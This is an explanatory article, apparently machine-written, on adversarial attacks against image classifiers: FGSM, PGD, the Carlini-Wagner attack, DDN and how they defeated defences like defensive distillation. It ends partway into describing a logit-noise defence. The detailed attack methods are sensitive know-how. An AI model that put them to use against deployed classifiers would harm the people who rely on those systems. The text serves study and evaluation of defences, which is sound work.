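# Logit Noise as a Defence Against Carlini-Wagner and Other Low-Distortion Attacks

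## Background: logits, adversarial examples and what an attacker knows

An image classifier uses the pixels of a picture to compute a score for each class, then uses the scores to choose a label. An attacker who can read those scores precisely can work out a tiny change to the picture that makes the label wrong. In *A Learning and Masking Approach to Secure Learning*, Nguyen, Wang and Sinha (2017) claimed that adding random noise to the scores can stop such attacks, at least those that change the picture very little.

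### From image to label

A grey-scale image enters a neural network as a list of numbers $x$, one per pixel, each between 0 and 1. The network's layers turn this list into one number per class. These numbers are the logits, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write as $Z(x)$. A last step, the softmax, converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, so that they can serve as probabilities:

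$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The label is the class with the largest probability.

Suppose a classifier has three classes, the handwritten digits 3, 8 and 5, and receives an image of a 3. The table gives invented but typical numbers for the original image and a slightly altered copy.

| Class | Logit, original | Probability, original | Logit, altered | Probability, altered |
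|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (true) | 4.0 | 0.80 | 3.1 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 0.18 | 3.3 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.04 |

The original's probabilities come from raising $e$ to each logit, which gives 54.6, 12.2 and 1.6, and dividing each result by their sum, 68.4. The classifier labels the original a 3 and the copy an 8.

The logit margin is the logit of the attacker's class minus the logit of the true class. If the attacker wants the label 8, the margin is 2.5 − 4.0 = −1.5 on the original and +0.2 after the alteration. A positive margin means that the 8 is more probable than the 3, because the softmax preserves the order of the logits. The ratio of the two probabilities is $e$ raised to the margin, so at −1.5 the 8 gets about 0.22 times the probability of the 3. Adding the same amount to all three logits would change nothing, since the probabilities depend only on the differences between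 logits. The 8 must also beat the third class, 5, so Carlini and Wagner compare the target's logit with the largest of all the others, which in this example belongs to the true class.

### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels it, with a change too small to alter what the picture shows. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in image classifiers in 2013. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are harder, and the difficulty depends on the label chosen, so Carlini and Wagner give separate results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest one.

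"Small" needs a measure. Two are common, the L2 or Euclidean distance and the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value:

$$\|x'-x\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i-x_i)^2}, \qquad \|x'-x\|_\infty=\max_i |x'_i-x_i|$$

The L2 and L-infinity distances between two images can differ a lot. MNIST, one of the two datasets used in most of the experiments here, contains handwritten digits of 28 by 28 grey pixels. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.1 but an L2 distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Turning one black pixel white makes both distances 1. The distortion of an adversarial example usually means its L2 distance from the original on this scale. The other dataset, CIFAR-10, contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles.

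Carlini and Wagner concede that neither distance matches human perception. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) still defends such measures, arguing that a classifier that fails against these narrowly limited changes will almost certainly fail against the less restricted changes a real attacker could make.

The usual score for a defence is its accuracy under attack, the share of attacked test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly. Images that the classifier mislabels even without an attack count as errors, so accuracy under attack cannot exceed accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 network that Carlini and Wagner trained in 2016 labelled 80% of clean images correctly, so an untargeted attacker did not need to alter the other 20%.

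Accuracy under attack depends on which attack is used. A defender wants to know the classifier's accuracy against the worst change within the limit, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this usually takes too much computation to find exactly. Testing with any actual attack gives an optimistic estimate, and random testing gives a far more optimistic one. In their example, a system that fails one time in a billion will pass a million random trials with a probability above 99.9%, whereas an adversary searches for the one failure.

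### Two attacks with a fixed budget

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the true label, and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the true label. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has an entry for each pixel, which is positive if brightening the pixel raises the loss and negative if darkening it does. FGSM keeps only the signs of these entries and moves every pixel by the same amount $\epsilon$, so the L-infinity distance is $\epsilon$. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the attacker's chosen label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

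Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such a crude step works. Suppose the logit margin is a weighted sum of the pixels, with $n$ weights of average size $m$. Moving each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the margin by $\epsilon m n$. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $m = 0.02$, the increase is 0.1 × 0.02 × 784 ≈ 1.57, enough to overturn the margin of −1.5 in the example above. If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the changes mostly cancel out. Their typical combined effect is 0.1 × 0.02 × √784, or about 0.06, if all the weights have size 0.02. The attack works because many small changes all push the margin the same way, and the attacker needs the gradient to choose the direction of each change.

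Real networks are not linear, but "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argued that they are close enough to linear for the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) to fool them. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, FGSM reduced the accuracy of a one-layer softmax classifier on MNIST to 0.1%. A deeper network's accuracy fell to 10.6%, and it gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is FGSM repeated in smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

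$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of allowed changes. The projection $\Pi$ returns any pixel that has strayed outside the limit to its edge. Because the attacker recomputes the gradient after each step, PGD can follow a curved loss that FGSM would overshoot. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses lay close together. They took this as evidence that an attacker who has only gradients will rarely do much better. It is a conjecture, and they present it as one.

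FGSM and PGD raise the model's loss as much as they can within a preset limit on the size of the change to the input. The Carlini-Wagner attack instead searches for nearly the smallest change that alters the predicted label.

### What the attacker knows

All of these attacks need gradients, which an attacker can compute directly only with access to the network. A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture, its weights and the defence. Nguyen and colleagues assume roughly this kind of attacker, who has the classifier's weights and can compute gradients, but who can influence the finished system only by submitting images and cannot alter its weights or inject anything into its inner layers.

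A query-only attacker can submit images and see the system's answers. Some systems return all the class probabilities and others only the top label, and some limit the number of queries. In the three-class example, the logit margin is the logarithm of 0.18/0.80, about −1.5, so an attacker who sees the probabilities can calculate it without seeing the logits. A query-only attacker can also train a substitute network on the answers and use its gradients to create adversarial examples, which often fool the original system too. For this reason, Carlini and Wagner call the white-box assumption realistic as well as cautious.

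Still, attacks work better when the attacker has access to the network. In 2017 the best networks of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of more than 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest white-box attacks they tried. Against attacks prepared without access to the network, accuracy was more than 95% on MNIST and 64% on CIFAR-10.

Security researchers have long followed Kerckhoffs' principle, which is to assume that the adversary knows the method. Cryptographers, for example, publish their algorithms and hide only the keys. Carlini and colleagues apply the same rule to classifiers. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

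Random numbers drawn afresh each time the classifier runs pass this test, provided that the attacker may know their distribution. A single random vector that the defender adds to every output fails, because an attacker with the weights can recover it from one query. If the defender always adds 0.3 to the logit for 3 and subtracts 0.2 from the logit for 8, for example, the attacker can find both changes by computing the clean logits and subtracting them from the observed ones. Against fresh noise, the same subtraction yields only a draw that the classifier has already used, and the next draw will be different. A fair evaluation of a noise defence therefore assumes an attacker who knows where the noise enters and how large it typically is, but not the future draws.

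The convention is still in use. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), for example, assumes an attacker who knows the whole defence except for one secret string of bits, and who plans the attack using a probability distribution over the string's possible values.

An attacker who cannot predict the next random draw can often try again, so the unpredictability may give less protection than it seems to. If an altered image fools a noisy classifier on 10% of runs, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of at least one success. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) calls this advantage of repeated queries the "Nag Factor". For every randomised defence studied in the paper, a version without randomness was just as robust.

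An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defence. Carlini and colleagues regard tests that use only non-adaptive attacks as nearly worthless as evidence of security, because existing attacks, with their usual settings, were tuned against older defences and may fail on a new one for trivial reasons.

### Defensive distillation and the turn to the logits

The example dates from 2015 and 2016. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed to protect a network by changing how its owner trains it. Their method, defensive distillation, uses a softmax with a temperature $T$, which divides every logit before the exponential:

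$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j/T}}$$

A high temperature flattens the probabilities. The owner trains a first network at a high temperature, say $T = 100$, and records the probabilities it assigns to each training image. The owner then trains a second network with the same architecture on those probabilities instead of the plain labels, again at $T = 100$, but runs it at $T = 1$ after training.

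Papernot and colleagues reported that the success rate of their own attack, which changes a few pixels at a time, fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Gradients shrank by a factor of up to $10^{30}$. The researchers took this as a sign that the network had become smoother, and so less sensitive to small changes in its input.

Defensive distillation seemed to work because it made the logits very large. During training the softmax divides the logits by 100, but training still pushes the probabilities towards the right answer, so the network ends up with logits about 100 times larger. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured this on MNIST: the absolute values of an image's logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in a distilled one. When the owner sets the temperature back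 to 1, the softmax no longer scales the large logits down. Multiplying the logits of the three-class example by 100 changes the margin from −1.5 to −150. The probability of an 8 is then about $10^{-65}$, which a computer working with 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient of the softmax output also rounds to zero, so an attacker who follows it gets no direction to move in, although the adversarial examples still exist.

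Carlini and Wagner repaired the pixel-by-pixel attack by dividing the logits by $T$ before computing the gradient and making two other minor changes. The repaired attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average.

A month later, in August 2016, Carlini and Wagner published attacks that bypass the softmax and work on differences between logits. As *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) later observed, the temperature is applied only after the logits are computed. Training at a high temperature makes the logits larger, but their gradients remain usable. The attacks succeeded for every image on every distilled network they tried. Across temperatures from 1 to 100, they found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the average distance to the nearest adversarial example their L2 attack found.

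A version of the older pixel-by-pixel attack already used the logits, but it also failed on distilled networks because it gave equal weight to changes in every logit. A rise from −100 to −90 in a class with almost no chance of being chosen counted as much as a fall from 10 to 0 in the leading class, though only the second affects the label. Using the difference between the target's logit and the largest other logit avoids both problems. Dividing the logits by $T$ did not make FGSM work, and Carlini and Wagner said that they could not explain why.

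By 2017, then, the most effective published attacks took their directions from the logits, and Nguyen and colleagues put their noise exactly there.

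## Low-distortion attacks and how the Carlini-Wagner attack works

An attacker who alters an image to get a wrong label must balance changing the image as little as possible against making the classifier score the wrong label as far above the others as possible. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) sorts gradient-based attacks into two families by which of these aims the attacker puts first.

Fixed-budget attacks, such as FGSM and PGD, put a limit $\epsilon$ on the change $\delta$:

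$$\max_\delta \; L(x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

A low-distortion attack, which researchers also call a minimum-norm attack, has no limit. It looks for the smallest change that produces the wrong label:

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) = t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

Here $C$ is the label the classifier gives and $t$ is the attacker's target class. For an untargeted attack, the condition is $C(x+\delta) \ne y$.

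*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann et al., 2018) points out that the low-distortion problem is harder. A limit on distance is easy to enforce, because an attacker can use a simple formula to shrink a change that is too large. No such formula exists for moving an image into the region that the classifier labels 8, because the shape of that region depends on the whole network.

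A fixed-budget attack succeeds or fails on each image at one value of $\epsilon$, whereas a low-distortion attack returns a distance for each image. The accuracy under attack at any budget is then the share of images whose distance is larger than that budget.

### How far the image moves and how far past the boundary it lands

The decision boundary between two classes is the set of images on which their logits are equal, so the logit margin is zero. An adversarial example lies at some distance from the original image and has some logit margin on the far side of the boundary. These two quantities can vary separately, though people often use the word "small" without distinguishing between them.

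This example uses invented numbers and assumes that the margin rises linearly with L2 distance. The image of a 3 from the earlier example starts with a margin of −1.5 for an 8, which rises by 10 per unit of distance in the best direction. A second image also starts at −1.5, but its margin rises by only 0.5 per unit.

| Image | Rise in margin per unit of distance | L2 distance moved | Final margin |
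|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0.15 | 0 |
| First | 10 | 0.50 | 3.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 3.00 | 0 |

The first image moves by only 0.5, compared with 3.0 for the second, yet it ends much further inside the wrong class. At a margin of 3.5, the classifier assigns an 8 about 33 times the probability of a 3, whereas at a margin of zero the two are equally probable. So a low-distortion attack may need a large change if the network is hard to fool, and a tiny change may carry an image well past the boundary. A low-distortion attack that works perfectly moves the image only as far as needed to cross the boundary.

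### The objective

Szegedy and colleagues posed the low-distortion problem in 2013. They minimised the cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use in training, plus a constant times the squared distance. Carlini and Wagner kept this general approach but changed nearly every part of it.

The condition $C(x+\delta)=t$ is either true or false, so it has no gradient to follow. Carlini and Wagner replace it with a function $f$ that is zero or less when the classifier gives the label $t$ and positive when another class is ahead:

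$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The inner part is the largest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, which is the logit margin with its sign reversed. The confidence parameter $\kappa$ (kappa) is zero or positive and sets the margin at which $f$ stops falling.

In the three-class example with 8 as the target, $f$ = 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5 on the original image. On the altered copy, the logit difference is 3.1 − 3.3 = −0.2. With $\kappa = 0$, the outer maximum raises this to 0, so increasing the 8's logit further would not reduce $f$. With $\kappa = 5$, $f$ is −0.2, and the attack can keep reducing it by raising the margin until the margin reaches 5.

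In Rony and colleagues' version of the untargeted attack, the inner part becomes the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. Carlini and Wagner preferred to run the targeted attack against every wrong class and keep the result closest to the original input. They regard this as slower but often more accurate.

The attack then minimises the squared distance plus $c$ times $f$, where the constant $c$ sets how much the label counts against the distance.

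### Legal pixels, the optimiser and the search for c

Every pixel must stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner ensure this by searching over a new variable $w$ instead of over the pixels:

$$x'_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If $w_i = 0$ the pixel is 0.5, a mid-grey, and if $w_i = 3$ it is 0.998. The optimiser may choose any $w$ it likes and the image remains legal. The complete problem is

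$$\min_w \; \big\|\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1) - x\big\|_2^2 + c \cdot f\big(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)\big)$$

Carlini and Wagner tried two alternatives to the tanh formula for keeping pixels in the valid range. Clipping pixels after each step can disrupt an optimiser that uses information from earlier steps, because clipping moves the image from where the last step put it. Clipping them inside the objective can leave a pixel stuck well above 1, where the gradient is zero because small changes have no effect. In their MNIST tests, the average distortion for a random target was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective. The tanh formula is therefore convenient, but it does not explain the attack's strength.

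Carlini and Wagner minimise the objective with Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and gives each variable its own step size. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good adversarial examples but took longer. Adam came within 5% of the optimum in 1,000 iterations on 92% of runs, but they ran it for 10,000.

If the constant $c$ is too small, the distance term dominates and the image stops short of the target class. If it is too large, the first steps follow whatever route lowers $f$ fastest, and the attack settles on a larger change than necessary. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with values below 0.1, while values above 1 always succeeded but gave larger distortions. The best value also varies between images. When Rony and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST, it ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a factor of about 65,000.

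The attack uses binary search to look for the smallest $c$ that works, repeating the whole minimisation with a larger $c$ after a failure and a smaller one after a success. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the distortion at this $c$ was within 5% of the distortion at the best $c$ on 70% of attempts, and within 30% on 98%.

The attacker keeps the adversarial example closest to the original image found so far and replaces it only with a closer one. Because gradient descent can get stuck in a poor solution, Carlini and Wagner restart it from random points around the original image, no further away than the closest adversarial example so far.

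### Why κ = 0 leaves the image on the boundary

The straight-line example shows where the search ends. Let the margin start at $-m_0$ and rise by $g$ per unit of distance, and let $d$ be the distance moved. With $\kappa = 0$ the attack minimises

$$d^2 + c \cdot \max(m_0 - g d,\; 0)$$

Before the boundary, this sum changes at the rate $2d - cg$ as $d$ increases. Past the boundary, the second term is zero and the rate is $2d$, which is positive, so the sum rises. If $c$ is at least $2m_0/g^2$, the sum falls all the way to the boundary, so its minimum is exactly at $d = m_0/g$, where the margin is zero.

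For the first image in the table, $m_0 = 1.5$ and $g = 10$. The smallest $c$ that works is 0.03, which moves the image by 0.15. With $c = 0.02$ the image would move by only 0.10 and still be labelled a 3. With $c = 3$ it would again move by 0.15. In this simple model a larger $c$ cannot push the image past the boundary, because $f$ stops decreasing there. On a real network a large $c$ may lead the search to a part of the boundary farther from the original image, but the distance term still pulls the image back towards the original. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) likewise notes that once the target class leads, the loss is zero and the algorithm only reduces the distance.

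Adam takes steps of finite size, so the image crosses back and forth over the boundary. The attack keeps the successful image closest to the original, which lies barely on the wrong side, with a margin slightly above zero.

With a positive $\kappa$, the same calculation gives $d = (m_0 + \kappa)/g$, so each unit of extra margin adds $1/g$ to the distance. For the first image, $\kappa = 5$ raises the distance from 0.15 to 0.65.

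Even rounding can undo a result so close to the boundary. The attack treats pixel values as continuous, but an image file stores only 256 levels. Carlini and Wagner found that rounding rarely affects FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.1$, but that they had to account for it in their own attack. Where necessary, they restore the misclassification by changing one pixel at a time by one level. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, a rough calculation suggests that rounding typically shifts the margin by about 0.01, if the rounding errors are independent and the margin rises by 10 per unit of distance. That shift is negligible at a margin of 3.5, but it can change the label when the attack has stopped at 0.005.

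### How much the objective matters

Carlini and Wagner chose $f$ partly by experiment. They compared seven objectives on MNIST, using 20 steps of binary search over $c$ and 10,000 iterations of Adam for each value. The table gives the mean L2 distortion for four of them, all with the tanh formula. The best case uses the easiest target, the average case a random target, and the worst case the hardest target.

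| Objective | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of logits (their choice) | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |
| Difference of logits, smoothed | 1.96 | 3.53 | 6.20 |
| Cross-entropy | 2.46 | 4.35 | 7.76 |
| Difference of probabilities | 4.55 (80% success) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |

Cross-entropy needed about a quarter more distortion than the difference of logits. The means leave out failures, so the last row's worst-case mean of 2.93 covers only the easiest 18% of the images, which is the only reason it looks good. The other three objectives in the table succeeded every time.

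Probabilities work badly because the softmax flattens them wherever the classifier is confident. With two classes, the target's probability $p$ changes with the margin at the rate $p(1-p)$, which is about one millionth at a margin of −14 and a quarter at the boundary. A $c$ large enough to start changing the image is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large near the boundary, so the distance term has almost no effect there. For cross-entropy, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about a millionth at the original image and a half at the closest adversarial example.

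Rony and colleagues describe how the same problem affects the optimiser. When the network is almost certain of the true class, the cross-entropy starts very low and grows by several orders of magnitude during the search, which makes it hard to choose a step size.

Logits avoid this because they change at a fairly steady rate. Carlini and Wagner tracked the target's logit along the straight line from each of 1,000 test images to its adversarial example, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found a correlation with distance above 0.9. One value of $c$ can therefore work along the whole path. Because the logit changes almost linearly, the invented example above is also less artificial than it may seem, at least between the original image and the boundary.

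The finished attack did better than these trials on MNIST, with mean distortions of 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60 in the best, average and worst case. On CIFAR-10 the means were 0.17, 0.33 and 0.51. The best-case mean for CIFAR-10 may slightly understate the distortion needed. If it includes the 20% of images that needed no change, the others needed about 0.21 on average.

### What κ does on another network

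All of Carlini and Wagner's main results use $\kappa = 0$. They introduced larger values for adversarial examples that must also fool a second network, whose gradients the attacker does not have. Two networks rarely have exactly the same decision boundaries, so an image just past one network's boundary may fall just short of the other's. A larger margin moves the image further past the first boundary, which makes it more likely to cross the second as well.

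To test whether adversarial examples transfer better at higher confidence $\kappa$, Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training images, and attacked one of them with $\kappa$ between 0 and 40. The share of adversarial examples that also fooled the other network rose roughly linearly until $\kappa$ was about 20, where it was close to 100%. When the second network was trained with defensive distillation, the share reached 100% only at $\kappa = 40$.

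These values are in units of logits, and they are large. At $\kappa = 20$ the first network gives the target about 485 million times the probability of the next most likely class. A margin of 20 amounts to near-certainty in an ordinary network but is modest in a distilled one, whose logits are much larger. Judging a value of $\kappa$ therefore requires knowing the typical size of the network's logits.

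*Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) notes that the Carlini-Wagner attack's default confidence setting, $\kappa = 0$, generally gives examples close to the decision boundary, and that higher values place them further from it. An evaluation that doesn't report $\kappa$ most likely used the default.

### DeepFool, DDN and their successors

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published a simpler low-distortion attack, DeepFool, in 2015. It treats the network as linear around the current image. Under that assumption, the distance to the boundary with each wrong class is the gap in logits divided by the length of that gap's gradient, the $m_0/g$ of the example above. DeepFool steps towards the nearest boundary, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the label changes. It is fast, but it stops at the first adversarial image it finds,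 even if a closer one exists.

In Carlini and Wagner's comparison, DeepFool needed a mean distortion of 2.11 on MNIST and 0.85 on CIFAR-10, while their own attack needed 1.36 and 0.17. The gap on CIFAR-10 may be partly due to the DeepFool implementation they used. Two years later, Rony and colleagues ran a different implementation on a network with the same architecture and got 0.18.

Rony and colleagues wanted an attack as precise as Carlini and Wagner's but fast enough to use during training. Their method, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), has no constant $c$. At each iteration it takes a step along the gradient of the cross-entropy, rescaled so that the gradient's size does not matter. It then makes the total change to the image 5% shorter than before if the current image already fools the classifier, and 5% longer if not. The image ends up alternating between the two sides of the boundary,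 and DDN returns the successful image closest to the original.

The table shows untargeted attacks on 1,000 images per dataset. The gradient counts are averages for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Gradients computed | MNIST, mean L2 | CIFAR-10, mean L2 | ImageNet, mean L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, full run | 36,009 | 1.40 | 0.154 | 0.47 |
| DeepFool | 25 | 1.97 | 0.180 | 0.38 |
| DDN, 100 iterations | 100 | 1.46 | 0.150 | 0.38 |
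| DDN, 1,000 iterations | 1,000 | 1.42 | 0.148 | 0.36 |

On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the full Carlini-Wagner run took more than 35 hours for the 1,000 images, while DDN with 100 iterations took under ten minutes. On MNIST the Carlini-Wagner attack was still slightly more precise than DDN, so DDN mainly improved speed. DeepFool's figure for MNIST covers only the 75% of images on which it succeeded.

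Later comparisons have limited the computation each attack can use. Cinà and colleagues gave each attack 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. They scored it by how close it came to the smallest distance that any attack in the test had found, so a score of 100% means that no other attack beat it on any image. Averaged over five CIFAR-10 networks, DDN and APGD tied for first place on L2 distance with 92.9%. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and the researchers turned it into a low-distortion attack by running it repeatedly with different distortion limits. Another attack, σ-zero, came first only for L0 distance, which counts how many values change, regardless of by how much.

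On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, the L2 scores were 98.9% for ALMA, 98% for DDN, 96% for the best implementation of the Carlini-Wagner attack and 67% for DeepFool. ALMA adjusts the weight on the label during a single run instead of using an outer search to find it. Another software library's implementation of the Carlini-Wagner attack scored only 65% on the same network under the same limit, so a defence reported to survive the attack may have been tested only against a weak implementation.

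The most recent comparison, *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), no longer includes the Carlini-Wagner attack. Scionis, Melis and colleagues looked for the best combination of low-distortion attacks for a given amount of computation. For L2 distance, their procedure selected ALMA, PDGD (which updates the image and the weight on the label together) and a low-distortion version of APGD. DDN was a candidate but was not selected. The researchers then compared the combination that needed the least computation with AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks behind the public ranking RobustBench, on 13 networks that had played no part in the selection. Measured by accuracy across the whole range of budgets, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of them.

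The Carlini-Wagner attack is still used to test adversarial robustness. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses it alongside AutoAttack, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as a stronger test than FGSM that requires more computation.

This progress has not moved adversarial examples deeper into the wrong class. Attacks are ranked only by how short their distances are, so one that stopped a little past the boundary would rank below one that stopped on it. If a classifier's scores never vary, increasing the margin doesn't help the attacker once it is positive.

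### What ordinary budgets allow

Most evaluations of defences give the attacker a distortion budget, and the usual budgets are well above these distances. Scionis and colleagues list the reference values for AutoAttack as 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L-infinity on CIFAR-10, and 3.0 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces the largest L2 distance that an L-infinity budget of 8/255 permits, which is 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74.

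| CIFAR-10, undefended networks | L2 distance |
|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, mean, larger network | 0.13 |
| Carlini-Wagner, mean, smaller network | 0.15 |
| Usual L2 budget | 0.50 |
| Most that 8/255 per value permits | 1.74 |

The distances in the first two rows come from Rony and colleagues. The usual L2 budget is more than three times the mean distance the attack needs, and the L-infinity budget permits an L2 distance more than eleven times that mean. Few images are exceptions, since the attack left the larger network with an accuracy of only 0.2% at a budget of 0.5. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner needed a mean L2 distance of 0.32 for an untargeted attack, about a tenth of the usual budget of 3.0. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$ in 2014, which permits an L2 distance of up to 7, while Rony and colleagues measured 1.40 for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

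Against networks trained to resist attacks, an attacker has less of the distortion budget left after reaching the decision boundary. For the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples, the median Carlini-Wagner distance was 0.61, so a budget of 0.5 is too small to reach the boundary on more than half of the images.

On an undefended network, however, an attacker with an ordinary budget has no reason to stop at the boundary. PGD keeps raising the loss past it until the steps run out. In the straight-line example, the boundary is at 0.15, and a budget of 0.5 gives a margin of 3.5. A budget of 1.74 would give almost 16, but this is only an upper limit. A real network is unlikely to stay linear so far from the original image, and changing every pixel value by the same amount is slightly less efficient than moving along the gradient.

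The Carlini-Wagner attack can also use the remaining distortion budget by raising $\kappa$. In the example, a budget of 0.5 allows any $\kappa$ up to 3.5. An evaluation that runs the attack only at $\kappa = 0$ leaves 70% of that budget unused.

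## The logit-noise defence and its reported results

Before anyone added noise to logits, researchers had tried to protect spam filters by hiding the decision boundary. Some had suggested, only in general terms, placing the boundary partly at random. Biggio, Fumera and Roli worked out when this should help in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation* (2008).

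### Hiding the boundary from a spammer

Biggio and colleagues treat spam filtering as a game. The filter's owner chooses a boundary between spam and legitimate mail, and the spammer then decides whether to alter a message. The spammer gains if the message gets through but incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the change. A spammer who knows the boundary makes the smallest change that crosses it, if the gain exceeds the penalty.

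In their example, the filter uses one of two boundaries with equal probability, and an attacker gains 5 by getting through. The attacker loses 3 by making a small change, which gets past only the first boundary, or 6 by making a large change, which gets past both.

| Spammer's choice | Net gain, first boundary | Net gain, second boundary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small change | 2 | −3 | −0.5 |
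| Large change | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A spammer who knows that the filter uses the first boundary makes the small change and gains 2. If the spammer knows only the odds, they expect to lose by making either change, so they send the message unaltered and the filter catches it.

This outcome depends on the values chosen. If getting through were worth 8, the small change would bring an average gain of 1 and the large one a guaranteed gain of 2. The spammer would then make the large change, and the filter would miss the message whichever boundary it used. An attacker who alters images has a similar choice between stopping at the boundary and accepting more distortion to move further past it.

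Biggio and colleagues tested the idea on SpamAssassin, an open-source filter that adds up the scores of many rules (619 in their set-up) and compares the total with a threshold. They trained 100 sets of weights for the rules, each on 1,000 e-mails drawn at random, and assumed that the filter's owner picks one set uniformly at random. The spammer knows all 100 sets but not which one the owner picked. Rewriting real spam to get around 619 rules was not feasible, so the researchers let a simulated spammer lower the rules' scores directly and measured the spammer's effort as the total reduction.

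On 55,419 test e-mails, the filter missed an average of 0.97% of the spam when the spammer changed nothing. It missed 19.55% when the spammer knew the chosen weights and 11.21% when the spammer knew only the 100 possible sets of weights. Hiding the choice therefore prevented a little under half of the increase in missed spam. The filter blocked 0.69% of legitimate mail in all three cases, since the spammer alters only spam. SpamAssassin's default weights blocked only 0.15% of legitimate mail, though they missed 9.78% of unaltered spam. Biggio and colleagues warn that too much randomness can cancel the benefit, because the owner may choose a poor classifier.

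The test is fair in that the spammer knows the method and the odds, which matters when testing any random defence. But the spammer moves only once and cannot try out messages on the filter. The owner keeps using the same weights once they are chosen, so a spammer who could send test messages might work out which set is in use. A defence that draws new random numbers on every run does not have this weakness.

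### A network that cleans attacked images

Nguyen and colleagues turned to noise after another defence had failed against the Carlini-Wagner attack. An attacker can exploit any input that the classifier mislabels, and any input within a small distance $\epsilon$ of a mislabelled one. They define robustness as the probability that an input lies outside this exploitable region, so a defender can raise robustness by shrinking the region that the classifier mislabels.

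To do this, they put a second network in front of the classifier. It receives an image, possibly an attacked one, and returns a cleaned copy for the classifier to label. The training loss for one image is

$$\|x - D(x')\|_2 + H\big(y, F(D(x'))\big)$$

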